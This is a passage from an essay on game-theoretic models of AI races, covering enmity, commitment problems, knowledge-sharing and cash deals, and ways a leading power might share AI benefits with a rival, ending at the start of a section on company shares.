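A rival that doesn't intend to start a war may still race, and racing makes everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model to show why. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster.

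Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader whose safety is *s*, the second team must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth no more than *s* − Δ to it. Losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by overtaking if *es* is no more than Δ, so the leader can set its safety as high as Δ/*e* without losing its place. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity would double the leader's safety to 0.5. Lower enmity reduced the risk in every version of the model, including those in which teams did not know one another's capabilities.

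A share of the winnings lowers enmity by making it less bad to lose. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculated the size of this effect for companies that promise to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the winner pledges a fraction *t* of the prize, the pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − *t*)/(1 − *td*). Here *d* measures how little the companies value the donations, from 0 if they value them as highly as keeping the money to 1 if they think them no better than a disaster.

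If the leader in the race just described pledges half its prize, with *d* at 0.2, enmity falls from 0.8 to about 0.44 and the leader's safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45. The leader's expected payoff still rises, from 0.25 to about 0.41, because it is much more likely to survive to enjoy the half it keeps. If it pledged 79 per cent, it could choose complete safety, and its payoff would be about 0.84.

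This argument for generosity appeals to the leader's self-interest, so it fails for a leader that is already far enough ahead to be safe, since such a leader gains nothing from a pledge. The formula also uses the same *d* for both sides. A state paying its rival would probably value the payment much less than a company values a gift to a charity it likes, because the rival could spend the money on weapons. And enmity falls only if the rival believes the payment will arrive, which the next section discusses.

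Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to two states that can either race or pause. Their "winner's advantage" runs from 0, where losing a safe race is as good as winning it, to 1, where the winner takes everything. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI. When they assume little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, their formulas imply that two evenly matched states would each pause, if the other did, once losing control seemed about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory was good. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers that threshold to about 0.8. For a state that is far behind, the threshold falls from about 4.2 to about 2.6, so a share helps, but that state remains much harder to persuade.

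Limited experimental evidence suggests that being behind matters in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a simplified AI race turned to unsafe development when it gave them a chance to recover from a disadvantage. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices once the researchers controlled for position in the race and earlier moves. These analyses were exploratory, though, and the players were not making decisions for a country.

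Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of the urge to race comes from the prize when three companies compete. He compares the risk when they race with the risk under a common rule on research speed. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest for commercial leadership closes over 90 per cent of the gap between the two risks. If the chance is 25 per cent, it closes 69 per cent. Both figures assume that the contest is removed first, and averaging over the possible orders lowers them to 65 and 44 per cent. The rest of the gap exists because each company ignores most of the danger its speed creates for the others, which sharing the prize would not fix. The inputs are assumptions about a scenario, so the estimate is only a rough guide even for companies.

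### Rank and relative gains

Some things, such as rank, don't grow with the economy. They are *positional goods*, which people value for having more of them than others do. Drexler thinks that abundance can soften this problem by letting everyone get richer in the same order. In his talk, the billionaires stay on top and build starships, while the poorest people have orbital spacecraft. That example preserves the existing order, but a leader that pulls ahead changes it, and the rival it hopes to satisfy moves down. Plan A, unlike the other offers, avoids this by matching the two countries' growth.

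Scholars of international relations debated a version of this objection for years. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) disputed the view that institutions could help states cooperate whenever they all stood to gain. He argued that states with no government above them also worry about who gains more. He wrote a state's utility as *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*), where *V* is its own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them.

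Suppose a rival holds half of today's economy and is offered a tenth of one a thousand times larger, and the payoffs are each side's gains. Measured in plain resources, the rival gains 99.5 times today's economy and the leader 899.5 times, so the rival should refuse if *k*, the weight it puts on the gap between those gains, is above about 0.12. Measured in logarithms, the rival gains 5.3 and the leader 7.5, so the rival should accept unless *k* is above 2.4. If the economy grew only tenfold, the logarithmic limit would be about 0.3. Growth can thus outweigh a good deal of envy if wants are satiable, though some level of envy is always too strong for it. An equal split is acceptable whatever the value of *k*, because both sides gain the same amount.

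Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco that concern for relative gains hinders cooperation most when there are only two states, and matters less as the number of states grows. A state that lets one competitor gain slightly more than it does can still be gaining on all the others. This argument is less reassuring for AI than for trade, since most of the offers involve one leader and one rival. Bringing in other countries would help only if they were strong enough for the rival to care about its position relative to them.

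Robert Powell's model is more useful here. In it, states worry about relative gains when a partner could turn its larger gain into military force and benefit from using it, not because they value such gains for their own sake. They can cooperate when using force would do the attacker more harm than good. On this view, a rival might tolerate being much poorer than the leader if the leader could not use its wealth to conquer it. Drexler says strong defences can make this possible even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the demonstration for another occasion. If he is wrong, a larger economy both helps and endangers the rival, because the leader can also spend its 900 on weapons.

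In Powell's (1996) account, the chance of war depends on how far the existing division of benefits differs from the distribution of power. An offer therefore has to reflect what the rival could take by force when it decides whether to accept, which may be a great deal early in the race.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a blog post, objects that dividing a good is always a relative matter. In its example, a dispute between India and China, accepting the status quo means that China keeps what it holds and India gets less than it wants, whatever goodwill follows. Drexler predicts that fighting over resources in the South China Sea will look absurd in a future of great abundance. He may be right about the oil and fish, but the governments concerned also claim sovereignty there, and AI will not create more of the sea for them to divide.

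### Power, ideology and rulers who fear for their position

Drexler admits that the desire for power over other people remains a problem. If one government wants to command another, no amount of production can satisfy both.

Bostrom and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that most people's appetite for power is satiable too. Most would rather be certain of running their own lives than have a 10 per cent chance of running ten people's lives and a 90 per cent chance of running none, not even their own. A country whose citizens felt this way might accept a guarantee of independence and a share of the wealth. But a country's leaders decide whether to attack, and people who rise to the top of a great power have usually competed for power all their lives and may be unusually hard to satisfy.

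A rival's ideological aims may or may not be satiable. If a government wants to run its own country according to its own doctrine, the leader can easily allow it. If it wants the whole world to live by that doctrine, it is competing with the leader directly. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a very rich world, even a tiny amount of generosity would satisfy many values that go unmet today for lack of resources. They call this "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. In their example, a state might become so rich that 0.1 per cent of its output could give everyone in the world an excellent life, and it would then matter only that it gave more than zero. But they apply this argument only to values that nobody directly opposes, which include healthcare in a poor country but not a rival's wish to spread its system of government at the leader's expense.

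Armstrong and colleagues mention that enmity could exceed 1, meaning that a team hated the other side enough to prefer disaster to its victory, but they leave such cases out of their model. A share might still lower enmity if the rival valued what it received, but it would do little if the rival objected to the leader's victory itself.

Rulers who fear losing office may judge the offer by whether it makes a coup or an uprising more likely, and a richer country is not always easier to control. Money that passes through the government can pay soldiers and officials, but services that reach citizens directly may make the government look unnecessary. Bostrom and colleagues observe that automated security and surveillance could let a regime survive without broad support. A frightened ruler might therefore want this technology, which a democratic leader would be most ashamed to supply.

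Rulers also have personal reasons to accept. Bostrom and colleagues think that medicine could free people from ageing soon after superintelligence arrives. An old ruler who believed this would have more to lose from a war than any of his predecessors, and so a strong reason to want a few years of peace. But a longer life would be a weak incentive if he expected to lose power and spend it in prison.

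## Why might a rival not believe the promise?

Even a ruler who wants a share of the leader's wealth has to ask how long the leader would keep sharing it. The leader would make its promise while the rival can still do it serious harm, but would have to keep it after the rival no longer can. This is Fearon's commitment problem. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides know a rising state's guarantee will be worthless once it dominates.

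Fearon modelled this with two states that divide something worth 1 in every period, forever. In each period the rising state announces how much it will take, and the declining state accepts or fights. Whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. The rising state would win with probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first period and with a higher probability *p*<sub>2</sub> in every later one. From the second period onwards it will take as much as it can without provoking a war, because nobody can stop it. The best it can do for the other side is to let it have everything in the first period. The declining state still prefers to fight at once if

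δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*(1 − δ)<sup>2</sup>

where *c* is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much it values a unit in the next period relative to a unit now.

Suppose δ is 0.9, which makes the whole stream worth 10. The rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 80 per cent, and war costs the declining state 1. Fighting now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 1 = 4 to the declining state. Waiting is worth 1.9, because it gets 1 in the first period and only 0.1 in each later period. Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, worth 5 to each, to war. But the rising state would revise the split in the second period, so the declining state can't count on it.

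Neither state in this model has misjudged the other's strength or intentions. The declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not an attack. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard. A promise of restraint would not remove that fear, because it covers only a rival's survival.

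Germany's position in 1914 was similar. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and their Austrian allies feared what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary hard enough to endanger the empire. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn into a more aggressive policy, and Austria would have had to put up with it. Fearon thinks such a promise was so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this made Berlin much readier to risk war, not that it caused the war by itself.

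Better information would not solve the problem and could make it worse. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of British policy before the Second World War. Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure how much he wanted. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, it became surer of his aims and concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy him. A rival that learned exactly what the leader's AI could do might also decide it had been right to worry.

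### What growth does to the promise

An example with two periods, today and tomorrow, shows how an AI boom changes the problem. Today the rival would win a conflict with probability 0.4, and fighting would cost it 0.1. The winner takes the output of both periods, and every unit of output is worth the same. Tomorrow the rival will have no way to hurt the leader, so the leader will pay only if it wants to.

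If output is 1 in each of the two periods, fighting is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the rival. The leader can hand over slightly more than 0.7 of today's output and pay nothing later. The rival doesn't have to trust the leader, because it is paid before it gives anything up.

Now let tomorrow's output be 100. Fighting is worth 0.4 × 101 − 0.1 = 40.3 to the rival, and the leader has only 1 to give today. Even if the leader gave all of it, the rival would still want 39.3 of tomorrow's 100. So the rival will acquiesce only if it believes the leader's promise of about 40 per cent of tomorrow's output, which the leader will have no need to keep.

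The boom makes sharing easier to afford in one sense, since a leader that paid 40 would have about 60 left, which is sixty times what the whole economy produces today. But it also makes the promise necessary, so the rival must take almost the whole offer on trust, whereas without the boom it would not have to trust the leader at all.

It would not help much if the rival kept some of its strength. If it could still win with probability 0.1 tomorrow, it could extract about 10 from the leader then. Adding all of today's output makes 11, far short of 40.3. Today's output could make up the difference only if the rival's chance of winning stayed at or above 0.394.

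These figures assume that war would leave the boom intact for the winner. If war destroyed half of tomorrow's output, fighting would be worth 20.3 and the promise would have to cover about 20 per cent. If war prevented the boom and tomorrow's output was 1 again, fighting would be worth 0.7 and a payment today would be enough. A rival would find it much easier to wreck data centres and chip factories than to capture them in working order. Sabotage that kept both countries where they are now, with the rival holding 0.4 of output in each period, would also be worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. A rival that can prevent the boom but not capture its gains is therefore much easier to buy off, unless it thinks the delay would let it catch up.

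Diminishing returns change the figures even more. Suppose that every doubling of wealth is worth the same, as in Drexler's calculation. Having nothing would then be infinitely bad, so suppose also that the loser of a war keeps 0.05 in each period. If the rival would have 0.9 today and 100 tomorrow after winning, it would value going to war the same as a certain 0.41 in each period, which is 0.4 per cent of tomorrow's output. Without growth, the equivalent would be 0.16 in each period, or 16 per cent of tomorrow's output. Growth therefore cuts the share of tomorrow's output that the rival requires by a factor of about forty.

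A leader would save almost nothing by breaking such a small promise. If the rival could store wealth, it might not even need a promise, because an upfront payment of 0.82 of today's output would give it 0.41 to use now and 0.41 to keep. But a government is unlikely to give four fifths of a year's output to a country it is worried about. If the rival can't store wealth, even all of today's output would not be enough, because the rival would still expect to be left with almost nothing tomorrow.

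| Assumption | What fighting is worth to the rival | What it must believe about tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 1 | 0.7 | Nothing, since a payment today is enough |
| Output of 100 tomorrow | 40.3 | A share of about 40% |
| Output of 100, but war destroys half of it | 20.3 | A share of about 20% |
| Output of 100, but war prevents the boom | 0.7 | Nothing, since a payment today is enough |
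| Output of 100, with every doubling worth the same | As much as a certain 0.41 in each period | A share of about 0.4% |

### How fast power shifts

The rival in the example goes from a 40 per cent chance of winning to no chance at all between one bargain and the next. A real decline might be slower, and Powell shows why that would matter. He considers a rising state and a declining state that divide an output of 1 in each period. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be what the rising state could secure by fighting, *M*<sub>2</sub> what the declining state could secure, and *B* the value of all present and future output. At time *t* the rising state can hand over the whole of the current output. It can also promise a share of later output, but nobody would believe a promise that left it with less than it could get by fighting later. So its best credible offer is 1 + δ[*B* − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1)], and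 the declining state fights if *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*) is greater than that. Rearranged, the condition for war is

δ*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t* + 1) − *M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) > *B* − [*M*<sub>1</sub>(*t*) + *M*<sub>2</sub>(*t*)]

The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the two states together save by not fighting.

If war destroys a fraction *d* of everything, and the states care about the future almost as much as the present, this condition reduces to Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning. A war that destroyed a fifth of everything would become unavoidable if that chance rose by more than 25 percentage points before the two sides could bargain again. If war destroyed half of everything, no shift would be large enough to make it unavoidable.

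The first section compared two equal economies, one growing by 20 per cent a year and the other by 4 per cent. If each country's chance of winning a war matched its share of their combined output, the faster country's chance would rise by at most 3.6 percentage points in a year. Two governments that renewed their bargain every year could avoid war despite this shift if fighting would destroy more than about 3.5 per cent of what was at stake, as any serious war between great powers surely would. But Aschenbrenner thinks that a country whose AI does AI research might pull far ahead within months. If that country's chance of winning rose from 50 to 90 per cent before the next round of talks, its rival could accept a credible offer only if war would destroy at least 29 per cent of what was at stake.

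When the shift is smaller than the condition requires, peace is possible but not certain. The leader may have to let the rival keep most of what both save by not fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising state takes those savings for itself, and war has a fixed cost that becomes tiny relative to a long enough future, as the cost of 0.1 did relative to an output of 100. A much smaller shift is then enough to cause a war. Powell's condition also makes a promise of cash look more credible than it is, because it assumes that a leader must fight to take back the rival's share, while a leader who pays by yearly transfer can stop paying.

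There are few historical cases to test this against, at least where the shift in power comes from economic growth. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid shifts of that kind "exceedingly rare", though a boom driven by AI might be the exception. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war, due more to the commitment problem than to the two sides' uncertainty about each other.

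A rival may also weaken itself by agreeing to talk. Fearon compares two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other to keep an agreement. In Powell's terms, a state that chooses to bargain lets the other side strike first, which shifts power towards the other side. If war destroyed a fifth of everything, no agreement would hold when a state's chance of winning was more than 25 percentage points higher if it struck first than if it was struck first. Fearon thinks that real first-strike advantages are rarely so large, and that they usually make other causes of war worse. A rival that relied on a surprise cyberattack might still worry that the leader would use the months of negotiation to strengthen its defences.

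Acquiescence can itself change the balance of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to demand more, and they fought a war both wanted to avoid. An AI leader that wants its rival to halt research asks for a similar concession, because the research is part of what gives the rival a claim to be paid. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which states can always get through a series of such concessions peacefully if each small concession shifts power only slightly, but bargaining can fail if a small concession produces a sudden jump in power. So a rival might agree to slow its programme step by step, but refuse the step that would leave the leader as the only one with superintelligence.

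The rival's leaders may not share in what their country receives. Suppose two states have an even chance of winning a war that would destroy a tenth of what they are fighting over. A ruler on one side keeps 80 per cent of his country's wealth while in office and 20 per cent if the opposition replaces him. He has an even chance of staying in office if there is peace, but a 90 per cent chance after a victory. His country would be better off at peace with any share above 45 per cent. In Powell's model of domestic politics, however, the ruler would accept peace only if his country got at least 67 per cent, and the other state would rather fight than give more than 55. The opposition would gain from peace and might promise him a larger share of the country's wealth in retirement, but he has no reason to believe it would keep that promise.

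### Paying in knowledge

Fearon noticed one possible solution. A rising state can have an incentive to give away some of the sources of its new strength, because this may prevent an attack. He thinks this explains the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let the other powers gain some too.

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, asked whether a leader in AI could do this with knowledge. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries that forgo nuclear weapons with civilian nuclear technology. They marked the draft as preliminary, and no later version seems to have appeared, so the results may not be final.

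In their model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with a fixed probability. Each discovery is useful in itself, and each new one at the frontier also has a small chance of being the breakthrough, which they call transformative AI. Nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that made it receives a prize and the other state suffers a loss. Research also sometimes causes accidents, which hurt both states no matter who caused them.

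The states also compete over the ordinary discoveries. If only the leader has a discovery, the leader earns its full value in every period, but if both states have it, they split the value equally. At the end of each period, the leader can share any discoveries the rival lacks. The rival can use these without causing accidents, since the leader has already made the mistakes.

Under the deal, the rival does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the rival an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. The breakthrough is the only discovery that does not trigger a transfer. If the leader ever fails to share, or the rival does research, both go back to racing and never cooperate again. Game theorists call this punishment a grim trigger.

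Under the deal, the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, the rival gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research, and both suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting. Each side therefore has something to lose if it cheats, but how much depends on the gap between them.

Stafford and Trager work through a case in which research produces a discovery 40 per cent of the time and each discovery has a 10 per cent chance of being the breakthrough. A discovery is worth 0.9 per period, the prize for the breakthrough is 1 per period, and the penalty for losing is 4 per period. The deal holds only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the leader is one ahead, the rival has a good enough chance of overtaking that it prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it feels safe enough to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager call this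 the Goldilocks effect.

With these numbers, a leader that cheats once keeps one more discovery to itself and earns 0.9 per period from it instead of 0.45. At a discount factor of 0.95, the extra 0.45 per period is worth about 9. The rival then does its own research and learns at about the same rate as before, so the leader gains nothing more. But cheating also brings extra accidents and the chance of losing the breakthrough. Winning the breakthrough is worth 5 more per period than losing it, or about 100 once it has happened, so even a small chance of losing deters the leader from cheating.

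When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm of losing from 4 to 1, the deal fails at every gap. The rival minds losing less and would accept the deal however close it was to the leader. But winning rather than losing is now worth only about 40 to the leader, so it would rather cheat and risk a race. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach, because the leader has more to fear from its rival. They also have a drawback if no deal follows. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning.

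The Goldilocks effect does not always apply. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a rival that is far enough behind will give up research without any payment. If they are worth somewhat more, a distant rival would keep doing research, but the leader may still share to avoid the accidents this would cause. The leader then has a reason to keep its promise however far ahead it gets, because the rival can always do harm by accident. If ordinary discoveries are worth too much, the states race however large the gap between them. Stafford and Trager do not say how governments would measure a unit of knowledge, but they suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date or disclose particular milestones on a schedule.

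### Why cash can unravel

Stafford and Trager also tried a version in which the leader pays money and shares no knowledge. The rival again does no research, but now the gap widens with each discovery the leader makes. A race threatens the leader less and less, so the most it would pay to prevent one keeps falling.

Suppose a rival five discoveries behind would give up racing even without payment. When the gap reaches five, the leader stops paying. When the gap is four, the rival knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it goes back to racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and has no reason to pay when the gap is four. The same reasoning applies at three, at two, and so on back to the start, where the rival refuses the deal. A single large payment at the start also fails, because the rival can take the money and keep racing. Knowledge sharing avoids both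 problems because the gap doesn't widen, so the rival's threat to resume racing stays as credible as it was at the start.

A cash deal unravels in this way if discoveries come quickly, because the rival can be fairly sure that the payments are about to end. If the chance of a discovery is 40 per cent per period, a rival one step from the limit expects only two and a half more periods of payment. If the chance is 2 per cent, the rival expects fifty more and may well prefer to take the money. Sharing knowledge works better than cash when discoveries are frequent but the breakthrough is still a long way off.

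In some of Stafford and Trager's cases either cash or shared knowledge works, and in some only cash does. They don't describe the cash-only cases in detail, but a likely explanation is that the knowledge deal requires the leader to hand over one discovery for each one it makes, whereas it can offer any amount of money, including less than a discovery is worth. Cash also has an advantage if something unexpected tempts the rival to rejoin the race, because a rival paid in cash will have fallen further behind. In some cases the rival accepts cash and the leader later stops paying, even though this starts a race, so an accepted cash deal may only delay the race.

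### What the two sides cannot see

So far we have assumed that each state can see what the other is doing. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time. First they let the rival do research in secret while it receives the leader's discoveries. If the secret research goes well, the rival may reach the breakthrough first. If it goes badly, the rival falls no further behind than it was when the deal began. However, the rival cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. For some values in the model, the rival gains by cheating, and the leader, expecting this, never offers the deal. For others, the deal holds even though the leader has no means of inspection. This happens if the breakthrough is far away, or if accidents are likely or harmful.

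Stafford and Trager then let the leader hide its discoveries. The rival can no longer ask for one discovery in return for each new one, so the leader instead hands over one on a fixed schedule. This can fail without anyone cheating. After a long unlucky spell, the leader may have nothing left that its rival lacks, and the rival cannot tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating. Still, a deal is possible for some intermediate values of the chance and usefulness of each discovery, provided that any one discovery is unlikely to be the breakthrough. They also think hiding would be harder in practice than in the model, because a leader would usually have to put a discovery on the market to profit from it.

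Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, are less encouraging about secrecy, though they model two AI companies and include no payments. Each company chooses how fast to develop while a safety threshold advances at a steady speed. Once either company's capabilities pass the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. If it is high, the leader pauses until safety or its competitor catches up. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible. Restraint is harder to sustain when each company can hide its newest capabilities until it deploys them, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to the United States and China. If so, a leader that feared a disaster enough would hold back without promising its rival anything, but it would risk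 letting the rival catch up.

A rival could try to hold the leader to its promise by staying strong enough to punish a breach, but that costs money. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he feared the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether it might be a duty to start the war at the best moment. Powell shows that at least one of two states will prefer war if fighting would cost less than the two of them spend on deterring each other. A rival that had to keep an AI programme and an army ready for decades to make sure it was paid might also come to prefer war.

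In Stafford and Trager's model, the rival cannot go to war. It can only threaten to resume racing, so the model does not show whether sharing knowledge would prevent the kind of attack that worried Fearon. The deal also ends at the breakthrough. After that, the leader collects its prize in every period and shares none of it, and the rival is worse off for having lost. With the numbers above, the breakthrough is on average 25 periods away, and the rival accepts the deal because it would probably lose a race anyway and can collect discoveries while it waits. If most of the wealth from AI arrives after the breakthrough, the rival will then face a leader that no longer needs to pay, as in the two-period example.

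## Should the share be money, access, technology or ownership?

In the two-period example, the rival had to rely on a promise because today's output was too small to compensate it for giving up a claim on tomorrow's. It would need less trust in the leader if the leader could hand over something now that becomes valuable later. Technical knowledge, chip factories and company shares can all gain value in this way to some degree, but cash mostly can't.

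A rival will want to know whether the leader can take the share back, whether the rival can check that the leader is delivering it, and whether the share will keep its value as the economy grows. The leader will worry most about how much the share strengthens the rival.

Dennis and colleagues describe three approaches to benefit sharing, which follow the stages of producing AI. A country can share the computing power, skilled people, data and information about training models that go into AI. It can also share access to the finished systems, or the financial proceeds, including stakes in AI companies. Their report is mostly about poorer countries, but the difficulties they find with each approach also affect an offer to a rival, and some are worse in that case.

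### Money

Cash is the most flexible form of share. Dennis and colleagues point out that recipients can spend it on AI or on anything else, so they may value it more than goods worth the same amount. That flexibility is a drawback for a leader worried about its rival's army, because the rival could spend the cash on it.

Suppose the leader's output is 100 and grows by 20 per cent a year. A one-off payment of 20 is a fifth of its output now but only about 3 per cent in ten years' time, and once the leader has paid, it has nothing left to withhold. An annual payment of 5 leaves the leader with something to withhold, but it falls from 5 per cent of output to 0.8 per cent after ten years and 0.13 per cent after twenty. If the payment still buys the same goods, a rival whose wants can be fully met loses nothing, but a rival that cares about its relative position loses out as its share shrinks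 almost to nothing.

A fixed percentage of output avoids the shrinkage, since 5 per cent would come to 31 in the tenth year and 192 in the twentieth. But the rival would then have to rely on the leader's own measurement of its output. If AI systems spend much of their time building better AI for the company that owns them, nobody buys that work, so statisticians have to guess its value. A percentage of company profits might be easier to audit, though companies can move profits between subsidiaries and countries.

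Under any formula, the leader can stop paying, and may do so once the rival is no longer a threat. Earlier promises to share wealth are not encouraging. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid, and in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised its non-profit arm anything above the cap. By January 2025, Dennis and colleagues were citing press reports that the company planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Unlike the people who stood to gain from these promises, however, a rival can retaliate, at least at first.

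Dennis and colleagues also find legal and practical obstacles. Directors who give profits away may breach their duty to shareholders, so the Windfall Clause proposes that companies commit to giving before the profits exist. Governments can tax the profits instead, but someone still has to decide who in the recipient country gets the money. Outsiders who pay citizens directly are deciding how another country allocates its resources, while money paid to the government may serve political ends. A rival's government is also unlikely to let the leader pay its citizens directly.

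Money is also useful only if the rival can buy things with it. Much of what an AI boom produced would be for sale in the leader's country, so the leader could keep paying and still make the money worth much less by banning exports.

### Metered access to models

Access to the leader's AI could keep its value better than a fixed payment, because the service improves whenever the leader's models do. Developers usually get access through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send requests to a model running on the provider's computers. The provider can meter usage, refuse dangerous requests, and cut a customer off.

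Offering a rival access would reverse present practice. In January 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The rival might not see the change as generous. Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could restrict trade in technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to ease the restrictions in return for concessions. Beijing could easily see an American offer to relax chip export controls that way.

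Metered access to a model strengthens a rival less than a copy of the model would, because the provider can limit how customers use and modify the model. The leader could also withhold the capabilities that matter most for national security, but Dennis and colleagues think this would be hard and that the remaining capabilities might bring limited benefits.

The rival can test how good the service is, but it can't see whether the leader is keeping a better model for itself. It also has to send its requests to the leader's computers, and few governments would want to run a finance ministry that way, let alone an army. A rival could keep its own models ready in case the leader cut it off, but it would then be maintaining the programme that the offer was supposed to make unnecessary.

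If a leader publishes its model's weights, it can't later take the model away from a rival, because nobody can recall a file that people have already downloaded. But publishing also gives the weights to everyone else, including terrorists, and the rival gets them whether or not it has agreed to anything. A leader that wants something in return would have to give the weights to the rival privately.

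The leader has its own reasons to keep sharing some benefits with the rival. The United States shares data on objects in space with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI for cyber defence or for detecting epidemics, because attacks and diseases cross borders. Withdrawing this help would put the leader at risk too, so the rival can reasonably expect it to continue. However, these services would probably be only a small part of the wealth from AI.

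### Chips and technical knowledge

The leader can't easily take back chips once they are on a rival's territory. It could instead rent out computing power over the internet, but this has the same weakness as metered access. Designers might build controls into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues think this would need substantial further research.

A fixed stock of chips soon matters less if the world's computing power keeps growing. If that total doubled every year, a rival that received a fifth of it now and nothing afterwards would have about 0.6 per cent after five years. A promise of chips is therefore useful only if it includes continued deliveries. The leader could stop delivering, but the rival would keep the chips it already had.

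The rival could escape this dependence by making its own chips, but Dennis and colleagues note that single companies control several stages of production. The Dutch firm ASML, for example, makes the lithography machines that print the circuits. Dennis and colleagues think help with manufacturing is most likely to succeed where related industries already exist. That makes it a poor way of helping most developing countries, but it could work very well for China. However, China is also the country that an American leader would be most reluctant to strengthen.

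The leader can't take back knowledge once it has shared it. The rival can test whether a training method works, but not whether it is the newest one. According to Dennis and colleagues, sharing one resource alone may achieve little, because training methods are of limited use without the computing power and skilled people to apply them. This is a problem for anyone helping a poor country, but it gives a leader some control over how much it concedes to a rival, since it could publish its methods and still limit the supply of chips. Its companies would probably resist publishing them, because many regard those methods as the core of their business.

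#### A joint US–China laboratory

In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the United States and China should get powerful AI together. A model is only computer code, so one country can use it without getting in another's way, and either country could share a new leading model with the other at almost no cost. They contrast giving up advanced AI with nuclear disarmament. Countries that make fewer weapons can spend more on food and housing, but countries that gave up advanced AI would also give up its civilian benefits.

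A promise to share would not be credible, because the United States or China could secretly build a better model and hand over an inferior one. To solve this, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory better than any other in the world. It could merge a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and both governments would direct their AI investment to it. The laboratory would train one model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions to suit each country's politics and values. The two countries would also divide *inference compute*, the computing power used to run models, roughly equally.

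This last condition would require the leader to give up a lot. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a country with 10,000 times less computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies of the model. If the United States had four fifths of the two countries' inference compute, an equal split would transfer 30 per cent of the total to China. The United States would also lose its lead, which is a real sacrifice even if the file is free to copy.

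A joint laboratory lets the rival check what it receives better than the other forms do, because the rival's own researchers help build the model. Those researchers would also take home knowledge that the leader could not withdraw. But a joint laboratory doesn't fully solve the problem of secret models. Either government could have a small hidden team improve the laboratory's latest model, which would probably be much easier than building a better one from scratch. Unless inspectors could find such teams, the laboratory would have to improve its models faster than the teams could.

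### Shares in the companies

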